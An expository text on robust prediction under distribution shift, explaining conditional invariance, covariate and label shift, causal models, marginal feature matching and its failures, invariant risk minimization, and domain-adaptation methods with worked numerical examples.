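# Conditional invariance across environments as a basis for robust prediction

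## Prediction when training and deployment data differ

A feature is conditionally invariant if its distribution among examples with a given label stays the same across settings. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study this property because predictors that rely on other features can fail outside the setting their training data came from. For example, in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) trained a neural network to tell whether the person in a photo wears glasses. They had altered the training photos so that those of people with glasses had lower image quality than those of people without. The network erred on 2% of new photos with the same pattern, but on 65% of photos with the pattern reversed, which is worse than chance. It had evidently come to rely on image quality, and training did not discourage this because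 image quality predicted the label very well in the training data.

### Environments and risk

An environment, or domain, is a setting whose data all come from a single probability distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Each example has an input X (the pixels of a photo, a patient's measurements) and a label Y (glasses or no glasses, ill or well). The source environments supply the labelled examples for training, and the target environment is where people will use the predictor. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on labelled records from a few hospitals and then used at a new one, where staff collect and process data differently.

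A loss function ℓ(Y, f(X)) scores the answer of a predictor f against the true label. The simplest one is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f under a distribution F is its expected loss,

E_F[ℓ(Y, f(X))],

which for the 0–1 loss is just the probability of an error. Since F is unknown, nobody can compute the risk exactly. Ordinary training therefore minimizes the average loss over the n training examples, usually with a penalty on the complexity of the model:

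(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + γ · pen(f).

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call the resulting predictor the pooled estimator because it treats all examples alike, regardless of which environment or person they came from.

There is good theory for the pooled estimator as long as the distribution does not change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, review a standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in a given class satisfies

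risk(f) ≤ training error(f) + √{ [h(log(2n/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / n },

where h measures the capacity of the class (its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can assign labels in every possible way). The square-root term shrinks as n grows. But the risk on the left refers to the same distribution that produced the training examples, and the proof needs those examples to be independent draws from it. A bound of this kind concerns the 2% error and has no bearing on the 65%. A million more photos with the same pattern would not have helped. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's own example is a vision system that recognizes cows reliably until one of them stands on a beach.

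### Worst-case risk

To ask for more than good performance on the source, one has to write down a set 𝓕 of distributions and look at the largest risk that f has on any of them:

sup_{F ∈ 𝓕} E_F[ℓ(Y, f(X))].

The worst-case risk is the supremum ("sup") of the risk across environments, which is the largest value or the limit that the values approach. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives the example of a statistician who has data from ten countries and wants predictions that are also accurate in every other country.

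No guarantee is possible without specifying 𝓕. If 𝓕 contains every distribution, then for any classifier f, some member of 𝓕 has the same inputs as the source but a true label that always differs from f(X). Under that distribution f is always wrong, so its worst-case risk is 1. Since this holds for every classifier, the criterion cannot rank them. More source data would not help, because it does not limit what the target may look like. Wu and colleagues therefore call the problem ill-posed, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) conclude in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that learning from the training set is then arguably pointless. If 𝓕 instead contains only the training distribution, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk and the pooled estimator is a sensible choice.

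The best predictor depends on which distributions 𝓕 includes. One common option is to include every distribution within a small distance of the training distribution. This covers slight changes of any sort, but not a complete reversal of the glasses pattern. For linear regression, Bühlmann instead considers all environments that shift the inputs, however strongly, without acting directly on Y or altering the mechanism that leads from X to Y. The predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error over that set uses the causal coefficients, which are the effects on Y of its direct causes. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen want protection against strong changes in some aspects of an image, such as its quality, but not in others. Enlarging 𝓕 can never lower the worst-case risk, so it makes sense to leave out changes that one has good reason not to expect.

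### Covariate shift and label shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be written as P(X) P(Y|X) or as P(Y) P(X|Y). Each of the two best-known assumptions about how the source and target distributions differ keeps one conditional factor, P(Y|X) or P(X|Y), the same in both.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, mention a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population. The mix of ages changes, but a patient of a given age with given measurements is as likely to be ill as before. The usual correction, importance weighting, weights each training example by how much more common such inputs are in the target than in the source. It has limits even when the covariate shift assumption is true. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal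 Learning*, point out that training on finite data may favour a simple rule that fits well where source inputs are common but badly where target inputs are common. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that, even if covariate shift holds and a single predictor does well in both environments, this is not enough for successful adaptation without target labels, and the inputs of the two environments must also resemble each other.

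Label shift is a change in the class proportions P(Y) with P(X|Y) unchanged. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example of an outbreak that makes pneumonia more common without changing the symptoms it causes. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a coughing patient a probability of 0.0009/0.1008, or about 0.9%, of having it. When 5% of patients have it, the probability is 0.045/0.14, or about 32%. A rule fitted before the outbreak would therefore greatly underestimate a coughing patient's probability of pneumonia during it.

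Many real shifts are neither covariate shift nor label shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a research dataset of brain scans, mostly from older patients and a high-resolution scanner, and a clinic with younger patients and a conventional scanner. The scanner changes how a given tumour looks, and the age mix changes which tumours occur. Butler and colleagues regard such joint shifts as more common than not in healthcare. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues explain in *When Shift Happens* (2025) that a frequent cause is a hidden factor that affects both X and Y. A factor that affects only Y produces label shift if Y influences X, and one that affects only X produces covariate shift if X influences Y. When a factor affects both, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can change together. For instance, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

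In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 169 pairs of source and target in tabular data (census and traffic records) where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They attributed the fall mainly to a change in P(Y|X) in 80% of the pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues again found this kind of change to be the most common in a later, larger version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023). These results are strong evidence against assuming covariate shift in tabular data. They are weaker evidence about images, where, as Liu and colleagues note, people usually assign the label by looking at the input, so P(Y|X) can change less. The results do not by themselves count against label shift, which also changes P(Y|X), as the cough example shows.

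Reddy and colleagues tested both assumptions on eight tabular datasets. They estimated I(X;E|Y), the information the environment E carries about X once Y is known, which is zero exactly when P(X|Y) is the same in every environment. They also estimated I(Y;E|X), the corresponding measure for P(Y|X), and found both above zero in all eight datasets. The estimates of I(Y;E|X) look unreliable. By the chain rule, I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) must equal I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X), but for their hospital-readmission data the first sum is 0.175 and the second is 2.129. Most of the second sum is the estimate of 2.032 for I(Y;E|X), which is more information than a yes-or-no label can carry. Solving for I(Y;E|X) from the other three estimates gives 0.078, and the same calculation gives a positive value for each of the other seven datasets. So both measures are probably above zero in all eight datasets, as reported, but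 P(Y|X) probably changes much less than the published estimates indicate.

### Causal models and the direction of prediction

Knowing which distributions changed is often not enough to choose a remedy. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try importance weighting, but it does not help because the second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to calibrate the monitors. Telling such cases apart requires a description of how the data arise.

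A structural causal model is such a description. It has one equation for each variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for random noise. In the simplest case the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the model into a graph. For pneumonia (Y) and cough (X) the equations are Y := f_Y(U_Y) and X := f_X(Y, U_X), and the graph is

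pneumonia (Y) → cough (X).

An intervention is an outside change to one variable that leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. The strictest kind replaces the variable's equation with a constant. If a clinic gives every patient a perfect cough suppressant, this sets X to "no cough", but the equation for Y still holds, so the pneumonia rate does not change. Observing that an untreated patient does not cough, however, is evidence against pneumonia. A perfect vaccine intervenes on Y instead. During the outbreak described above, it would also reduce coughing from 14% of patients to 10%, because the equation for X takes Y as an input. Milder interventions, such as adding a random shift to a variable, also leave the other equations unchanged.

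Predicting a cough from a disease is causal prediction, from cause to effect. Inferring the disease from the cough is anticausal prediction, from effect to cause. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest a practical test, which is to ask whether editing the picture beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photo of the skin would not have changed a pathologist's biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photo is anticausal. Editing a scan would have changed the tumour outline that a radiologist draws on it, so predicting the outline is causal. Detecting glasses is anticausal if the label records whether the person really wore glasses, because the glasses cause the pixels. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concede that a label someone attaches after looking at an existing picture is better thought of as an effect of the picture.

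The direction matters because of a principle that Schölkopf and colleagues call independence of mechanism and input. The process that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each value of the cause occurs, so if one of them changes there is no reason to expect the other to change as well. In the pneumonia model, P(Y) depends only on f_Y and U_Y, and P(X|Y) depends only on f_X and U_X. Winter can raise the first without touching the second, and a cough suppressant does the reverse. The other factorization has no such separation. By Bayes' rule,

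P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X),

so P(Y|X) generally moves whenever either ingredient does. For anticausal tasks, then, the distribution of the input given the label is the more natural place to look for stability.

This principle is an assumption, not a theorem, and Schölkopf and colleagues make it for a cause and an effect with no hidden common cause. If old age both raises the risk of pneumonia and changes how the disease appears, a change in the age mix will shift both P(Y) and P(X|Y). Under the principle, P(X|Y) need not change when P(Y) does, but it still can. It did in the glasses experiment, where the relationship between image quality and the label was reversed between training and test. The relationship between frame shape and the label was not reversed, so a predictor that used only the frames would not have been harmed.

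### With and without data from the target

Researchers distinguish two versions of the problem by the data available during training. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled inputs from the target. In domain generalization, it has no target data, but it often has several source environments to compare.

Under label shift, unlabelled target data can be enough to estimate the new class proportions. In the earlier clinic example, 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others cough. If 14% of this month's patients are coughing, the new pneumonia rate q must satisfy 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14, so q is 5%. This calculation requires no new diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues generalize it to any number of classes by using the outputs of an existing classifier in place of the cough and solving a system of linear equations for the new class proportions. The method needs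 source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and a classifier whose pattern of errors gives the system a unique solution.

The same 14% could also arise if the pneumonia rate is still 0.1% and a cold going round has raised the rate of coughing among everyone else to about 13.9%. A coughing patient then has about a 0.6% probability of having pneumonia, not 32%. No amount of unlabelled data on coughs is enough to tell the two explanations apart, so domain adaptation still depends on an assumption that links source and target.

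Domain generalization relies entirely on its assumption about how the training and target data are related. It is often the only option, because the target may not exist yet at training time, or because, as Butler and colleagues note, privacy rules and limited computing power prevent retraining at each new site. Domain adaptation and domain generalization also call for different guarantees. For adaptation, Wu and colleagues compare their predictors with the best achievable risk on one particular target. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen have no target data, so they aim for a low worst-case risk over a set of possible targets. They do not need a record of which environment each training photo came from, provided they know, for some of the photos, which ones show the same person.

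## What it means for a feature to be conditionally invariant

A new camera or scanner usually violates the label shift assumption, because it changes how every class looks. Conditional invariance is a weaker assumption, since it requires only some function φ of the input to keep its distribution within each class. For example, photos may be darker in one environment than in another while the shapes in them are equally informative about the class.

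### The definition

Take M source environments with distributions P₁, …, P_M and a target with distribution P_T. Wu and colleagues call the feature φ(X) conditionally invariant if

P_m(φ(X) ∈ A | Y = y) = P_T(φ(X) ∈ A | Y = y)

for every source environment m, every label y and every set A of values that the feature can take. Someone who already knows the label of an example then learns nothing about its environment from φ(X). The class proportions P(Y) do not appear in the condition, so they are free to change. Label shift is the special case in which φ(X) is X itself.

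The feature can be a function φ of several measured variables. Suppose a new camera adds the same amount of brightness to two neighbouring pixels and changes nothing else. The distribution of each pixel given the label shifts, but the difference between the two pixels is conditionally invariant because the added brightness cancels. For images, φ is usually the first part of a neural network and is learned during training.

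If φ(X) has several components, the condition applies to their joint distribution, so checking each component separately is not enough. For example, two binary features might each equal 1 half of the time in both classes. In the source they agree whenever Y = 1 and disagree whenever Y = 0, and in the target the reverse holds. Each feature alone is conditionally invariant, but a rule that predicts Y = 1 exactly when they agree is always right in the source and always wrong in the target.

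A constant feature, such as φ(X) = 0 for every input, also satisfies the definition because its distribution given the label is the same in every environment, but it is useless for prediction. Usefulness is therefore a separate requirement, and a matter of degree. Wu and colleagues assume that some conditionally invariant features help to predict the label. Their benchmark is the classifier with the lowest target risk among those built on conditionally invariant features.

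The condition includes the target, so checking it directly would require labelled target data, which the learner does not have. Wu and colleagues use a separate term for features that are conditionally invariant across the sources but perhaps not in the target.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe core features as conditionally invariant given Y, but their formal model also conditions on an ID variable, such as the identity of the person in a photo. Among examples that share both label and ID, the core features have the same distribution across environments, but their distribution given the label alone can change if the mix of people within a class changes. For example, if the glasses-wearers in a new environment are mostly children, typical frames may be smaller.

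### A worked example

A toy version of the glasses experiment has one conditionally invariant feature and one that is not. Let Y be 1 for people with glasses and 0 for people without, with equal probability. The core feature C is 1 if the outline of a frame is visible in the photo. In every environment,

P(C=1 | Y=1) = 0.8 and P(C=1 | Y=0) = 0.2.

The style feature S is 1 if the image quality is low. In training, P(S=1 | Y=1) = 0.9 and P(S=1 | Y=0) = 0.1. At test time, these two probabilities swap. C and S are independent given the label. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities.

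| C | S | Share of training photos | P(Y=1 \| C, S) in training | Share of test photos | P(Y=1 \| C, S) at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.97 | 13% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 0.31 | 37% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 0.69 | 37% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 0.03 | 13% | 0.69 |

The rule with the lowest training error predicts the more probable label in each row. In training, that label always equals S, even where C differs, because S is more accurate than C. The rule's error is 10% in training and 90% at test. Predicting C gives an error of 20% in both.

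Using C alone doubles the training error. It is also not the best rule at test, where predicting the opposite of S would misclassify only 10% of photos, but nothing in the training data indicates that S will reverse.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies two-bit environments with this structure as an abstraction of Colored MNIST, an image task created in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The task is to predict whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the resulting label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% at test. Digit shape corresponds to C and colour to S. A network with ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test, while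 a network given only greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

### Invariance of the feature's overall distribution

Unlabelled target data show how φ(X) is distributed in the target as a whole, but not within each class. Many domain adaptation methods therefore use features with a weaker property, marginal invariance, which means that P(φ(X)) is the same in source and target. They minimize the source risk among predictors built on such features. Domain-adversarial training does this with two neural networks. One computes the features, the other classifies them as source or target, and training adjusts the first until the second can no longer distinguish them.

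An older theorem seemed to justify this. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, state it as

target risk(h) ≤ source risk(h) + d(source, target) + λ.

Here d measures the difference between the source and target input distributions that the predictors under consideration can detect. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target risk that any one of those predictors achieves. Marginal matching reduces the first two terms but does not account for λ, even though λ depends on φ.

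In the example, marginal matching selects the wrong feature. S is 1 for half of the photos in training, since ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5, and for half at test, where the two terms are swapped. C is also 1 for half of the photos in both. Both features are therefore marginally invariant, and the method selects S because its source error is 10% rather than 20%. The theorem still holds, but λ is 1 for predictors that use only S, so the bound is useless. For predictors that use only C, λ is 0.4. The learner cannot compare these values because computing λ requires target labels.

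Johansson and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which each input is a point in a square centred on zero and its label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points only in the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in source and target, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. But the rule that predicts source labels from the horizontal coordinate is always wrong in the target. Covariate shift holds for the full input, because the same rule assigns the labels in source and target, but it fails for the horizontal coordinate alone, because the label depends on the vertical one.

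*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives another counterexample, in which matching the distributions itself creates the problem. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either environment. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At each point, any rule based on the transformed input is wrong in exactly one environment, so its source and target error rates add up to 1. Conditional invariance would have excluded this transformation, because the transformed source and target distributions do not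 overlap within either class.

Wu and colleagues call f(X) a label-flipping feature if, for some class y, its correlation with the indicator of that class has opposite signs in source and target. S is label-flipping, since its correlation with Y is 0.8 in training and −0.8 at test, whereas C's is 0.6 in both. With two classes, a conditionally invariant feature can never be label-flipping, because the sign depends only on which class has the higher average value of the feature. With three or more classes it can be, because a change in class proportions can reverse the correlation. Suppose a feature averages 0, 1 and 2 in three classes. Its correlation with membership of the middle class is positive if most other examples come from the lowest class, and negative if most come from the highest.

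These counterexamples prove that marginal matching can fail, but they don't prove that it usually does. Wu and colleagues note that when it succeeds, it often predicts better than methods restricted to conditionally invariant features, because it can use more of the input. Unlabelled data can sometimes expose a label-flipping feature. In the table above, C and S agree on 74% of training photos but only 26% of test photos, so someone who already knew that C was conditionally invariant could detect the change in S without test labels. Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm that adds conditionally invariant features to marginal matching to reduce label-flipping.

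Marginal matching has a second weakness when class proportions change. Suppose half the source examples have Y = 1 but only 10% of the target examples do. If φ(X) has the same distribution in both environments, any predictor built on it outputs 1 equally often in both. The predictor's error rate in each environment is at least the difference between how often it outputs 1 and how often Y = 1, so the two error rates add up to at least 40%. Exact matching would also rule out C, since P(C=1) falls from 50% to 26%. In a two-class problem where class proportions change, a feature can be both marginally and conditionally invariant only if it is independent of the label.

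Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matches:

source error + target error ≥ ½ [d(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d(P_S(φ), P_T(φ))]²,

where d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the class proportions differ by at least as much as the features do. For a perfect match and the proportions above, it gives only about 7%, far less than the direct argument. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a lower bound of this kind that better alignment means worse joint error when label distributions differ. That is somewhat too strong, because a higher lower bound does not imply that the error itself rises at every step.

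Zhao and colleagues also observed a decline in target accuracy in practice when they applied domain-adversarial training to four source-target pairs drawn from three collections of digit images with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The collections also differ in appearance, so these results alone do not establish which difference caused the decline. Further tests with artificially unbalanced data produced a similar pattern, which makes class proportions a plausible cause.

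### Invariance of the label given the feature

A different property reverses the roles of label and feature, requiring P(Y | φ(X)) to be the same in every environment. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) lists the two properties as separate assumptions, each with its own error bound. For P(Y | φ(X)), it covers only the case where φ(X) is the whole input.

The example shows why they are separate. Suppose P(Y=1) falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while C given Y stays as it was. Then

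P(Y=1 | C=1) = (0.8 · 0.1) / (0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.9) ≈ 0.31,

down from 0.80. C is still conditionally invariant, but the label given C is not. The opposite case arises if C is a cause of Y. Let P(Y=1 | C=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | C=0) = 0.2 everywhere, and let P(C=1) fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Now the label given C is invariant, while P(C=1 | Y=1) falls from 0.80 to 0.31. Neither property implies the other.

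Invariant causal prediction uses the invariance of the label Y given the feature to find causes of Y. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on variables other than Y. For each subset of the measured variables, their method tests whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. It reports the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, all the reported variables are direct causes of Y with a probability of at least 95%, though the method may miss some causes.

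Their version focuses on linear models. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, extend it by testing whether Y is independent of the environment given the subset, without assuming linearity. The environment must be neither a direct cause nor an effect of Y. They applied the method to national fertility rates, with nine candidate causes and continents as environments, and it identified child mortality as a key cause. They concede that the choice of variables and environments is debatable, and that the method has difficulty detecting causes when there are more than two.

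This method is of little use for anticausal prediction. In the glasses example with fixed class proportions, the only subsets that pass are the empty one, because P(Y) does not change, and the one that contains only C. They have no variable in common, so the method returns no variables. This result is correct, since neither a visible frame nor low image quality causes a person to wear glasses, but it omits C, which a robust predictor needs. If the class proportions change, the environment acts on Y, which violates the method's main assumption.

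Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, aims at prediction and does not require the features to be causes of Y. It looks for a feature φ(X) and a single classifier w on top of it that is optimal in every training environment e at once:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over w and φ, subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rₑ(v∘φ) for every e,

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e. For squared error and the usual classification losses, such a w exists exactly when the average of Y given φ(X) = z is the same in all environments where the value z occurs. With labels 0 and 1, this average is P(Y=1 | φ(X)=z), so the condition covers the whole distribution of the label. For numerical labels it is weaker than the condition of Peters and colleagues, since the spread of Y around its average may vary.

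Solving this problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a version called IRMv1. It fixes w at 1 and penalizes the squared slope of each environment's risk with respect to w. The slope is zero if rescaling the predictions would not reduce the risk. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 75% for the best possible invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the features within each class across environments could in principle do equally well there, because digit shapes and class proportions are the same in every environment.

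The penalty does not always enforce the invariance that motivates it. Kamath and colleagues consider a two-bit problem in which the stable feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The unstable feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. With unlimited data, the test loss is about 0.18 for a predictor that uses only the stable feature, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the version of IRM that IRMv1 is based on, which restricts w to be linear. All three predict the same classes here, but their losses differ because they differ in confidence. The restricted method has the highest loss because it gives the unstable feature even more weight than ordinary training does.

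Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, respond by returning to conditioning on the label. They require the predictor's average output given the label, E[f(X) | Y], to be the same in every environment, which makes only the mean of the output conditionally invariant. Their practical version is even weaker and requires only that the average of f(X)·Y be equal across environments. In the glasses example, suppose all variables are coded as −1 and 1, f = aC + bS, and there is a second training environment in which S matches the label 80% of the time. The average is then 0.6a + 0.8b in the first environment and 0.6a + 0.6b in the second. These are equal only if b = 0, so the constraint eliminates S. Huh and Baidya assume that P(Y) is fixed and prove that, for linear predictors, this works in general if there are more training environments than unstable features and the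 environments differ sufficiently from one another.

If class proportions are the same in every environment, conditional invariance also implies that the distribution of the label given the feature is invariant, because P(φ(X) | Y) and P(Y) together determine the joint distribution. The converse need not hold. Suppose a risk score has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of people are ill in each of two towns. In the first town, 40% of people are at the low level, 20% at the middle and 40% at the high level. In the second, the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. Half of the people are ill in both towns, but 64% of ill people in the first town are at the high level, against 16% in the second.

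In a two-class problem where the class proportions change, a conditionally invariant feature can keep P(Y | φ(X)) fixed only if it identifies the class without error. If a feature value occurs in both classes, the class that has become more common is now more probable given that value. So when P(Y) changes, no feature that predicts imperfectly can both be conditionally invariant and keep P(Y | φ(X)) fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues argue for keeping P(Y | φ(X)) fixed, using a model in which the inputs cause the label and only P(X) changes. They show that for almost every such change, no informative feature is conditionally invariant. Their argument is sound for that model, but it does not apply to anticausal tasks, in which the mechanism from label to input can keep P(φ(X) | Y) fixed.

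### What follows for the error rate

Let g be any classifier that receives only φ(X). Within class y, it errs when φ(X) falls in the set of values to which g assigns another label. If φ(X) is conditionally invariant, the probability of that set given Y = y is the same in every environment. Hence the error rate within each class,

r_y = P(g(φ(X)) ≠ y | Y = y),

is constant. The same argument applies to the average of any other loss within a class, and to each specific kind of mistake, such as how often the classifier takes class 2 for class 3.

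Conversely, if every classifier built on φ(X) has constant error rates within each class across environments, then φ(X) must be conditionally invariant. For any set A of feature values, a classifier can output y outside A and some other label inside it. Its error rate in class y is P(φ(X) ∈ A | Y = y), so this probability must also be constant across environments.

The overall risk is a weighted average of these rates,

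Rₑ = Σ_y Pₑ(Y=y) · r_y.

If a classifier uses only a conditionally invariant feature, its risk r_y on each class y is the same in every environment. Its overall risk stays the same if the class proportions do. Otherwise it generally changes, though it can never exceed the largest r_y. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of people with glasses and 35% of people without. Its risk is 20% when the classes are balanced, 32% when only 10% of people wear glasses and 8% when 90% do. Conditional invariance therefore differs from having equal risk in all environments. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* encourages equal risk by penalizing the variance of the training risks.

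All these rates are averages over a class, so they do not imply that the prediction for a particular photo would have been the same if its quality had been different. That is a separate property, called counterfactual invariance.

A constant error rate is not necessarily low. The rule that predicts C errs on 20% of each class, so its risk is 20% for any class proportions. This rule is the best one based on C when the classes are balanced, but not when only 10% of people wear glasses. Even a visible frame then makes glasses only 31% likely, so the best rule based on C is to always answer "no glasses", which errs on 10% of photos. Making this improvement requires an estimate of the new class proportions.

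## Earlier domain-adaptation methods built on conditional invariance

Unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the new class proportions if P(X|Y) has not changed. In *Domain adaptation under target and conditional shift* (2013), Zhang, Schölkopf, Muandet and Wang considered what a learner can still recover if P(X|Y) changes too. Later methods built on their work by searching for conditionally invariant features, at first using unlabelled target data and then comparing several labelled sources.

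### Restricting how the classes change

The 2013 paper distinguishes three kinds of change in anticausal problems. Target shift is another name for label shift ("target" here means the variable to predict, not the target environment). In conditional shift, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) does not. In generalized target shift, both change. A hospital that replaces its scanner creates conditional shift if the proportion of ill patients stays the same, and generalized target shift if that proportion also changes.

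Unlabelled data show only the overall distribution P(X), which many different pairs of class distributions could produce. Zhang and his co-authors therefore allow only location-scale transformations. Within each class y, a feature in the target must have the same distribution as

a(y) · X + b(y)

has in the source, where a(y) stretches or compresses the values and b(y) shifts them. Both numbers are unknown and can differ between classes and between features.

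To see why this helps, suppose that a sensor's readings follow a bell curve in class 1 and are spread evenly over an interval in class 0. The target has five unknowns: a shift and a stretch for each class, and the proportion of class 1. The density of the unlabelled readings still has two steps, where the class 0 interval begins and ends. The height of either step times the length of the interval is the share of class 0. Subtracting the flat part leaves the bell curve of class 1.

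The method works here because no shift or stretch turns a bell curve into a flat distribution. If both classes follow bell curves, a location-scale transformation can move either source curve onto either target curve, so two opposite labellings fit the data equally well. In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015) call the target distribution "generally identifiable" under the restriction, meaning that the available data usually determine it uniquely. Two bell curves are an exception and require a further assumption, such as that the classes have moved as little as possible. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) makes an assumption of this sort by pairing source and target classes through optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

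According to Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf, the 2013 method classified remote-sensing images much better than the alternatives. Its main weakness is that it applies the location-scale assumption to every feature, although some features may be very noisy or change in other ways.

### What several sources add

With several labelled sources, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf can drop the location-scale assumption. They assume instead that each class distribution in the target is a weighted sum of the distributions of that class in the n sources,

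P_T(X | Y=c) = Σᵢ αᵢc Pᵢ(X | Y=c), with Σᵢ αᵢc = 1.

This is plausible if, for example, images differ only in lighting, there are a few basic kinds of lighting, and the sources cover all of them. The weights may be negative as long as the weighted sum is still a probability distribution. The method chooses the weights and the class proportions so that the resulting overall distribution matches that of the unlabelled target data.

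A perfect match identifies the right class distributions and proportions under one further condition. If we take one weighted sum of the sources' distributions for each class, the nonzero sums must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, whatever weights are used for each class.

On real data, the gains over a classifier trained on the pooled sources varied. For product reviews with four possible labels, the best version was 51.7% accurate, compared with 48.4% for pooling. For object recognition, its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 49.7% for pooling, when the target photos came from a high-resolution camera, but the two were almost equal when the photos came from Amazon's website or the Caltech-256 collection. The review experiment favoured the method because Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf drew the target reviews from the same four product categories as the sources.

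### Conditional invariant and transferable components

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, returned to a single source but no longer required every feature to be usable. They looked for a few linear combinations WᵀX of the D original features, where W is a D × d matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. The combinations are conditional invariant components (CIC) if P(WᵀX|Y) is the same in source and target. They are conditional transferable components (CTC) if this holds after a location-scale transformation within each class. In the earlier example of two equally brightened pixels, the difference between the pixels is an invariant component, and each pixel is a transferable one.

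Because the target has no labels, the method cannot compare P(WᵀX|Y) directly. It constructs a version of the source with adjustable class proportions,

P_new(WᵀX) = Σ_c P_new(Y=c) P_S(WᵀX | Y=c),

and then chooses W and P_new(Y) to make this mixture match P_T(WᵀX). Marginal matching, by contrast, keeps the source's original proportions. If P(Y) is the same in source and target, the two approaches coincide.

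In a two-class example by Gong and colleagues, the share of class 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. One feature is conditionally invariant, while the mean of another shifts from 3 to 4 within class 1. With the original class proportions, the mismatch between source and target is 0.077 for the invariant feature and 0.024 for the other, so marginal matching selects the wrong feature. With adjusted proportions, the mismatch falls to 0.0002 for the invariant feature and rises to 0.064 for the other.

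### When matching the mixture is enough

In the earlier cough example, an overall rate of 14% could mean either that pneumonia has risen to 5% or that it is still at 0.1% and a cold is going round. A more detailed feature can sometimes settle the question. Suppose that the source data have the following pattern:

| | No cough | Mild cough | Severe cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 10% | 30% | 60% |
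| No pneumonia | 90% | 10% | 0% |

If pneumonia rises to 5% and nothing else changes, 86% of all patients have no cough, 11% a mild one and 3% a severe one. Changing the class proportions in the source to 5% with pneumonia and 95% without reproduces all three percentages. If a cold has instead caused extra mild coughs, about 13.9% of patients have a mild cough and 0.06% a severe one. No choice of class proportions reproduces these percentages, which shows that cough is not conditionally invariant.

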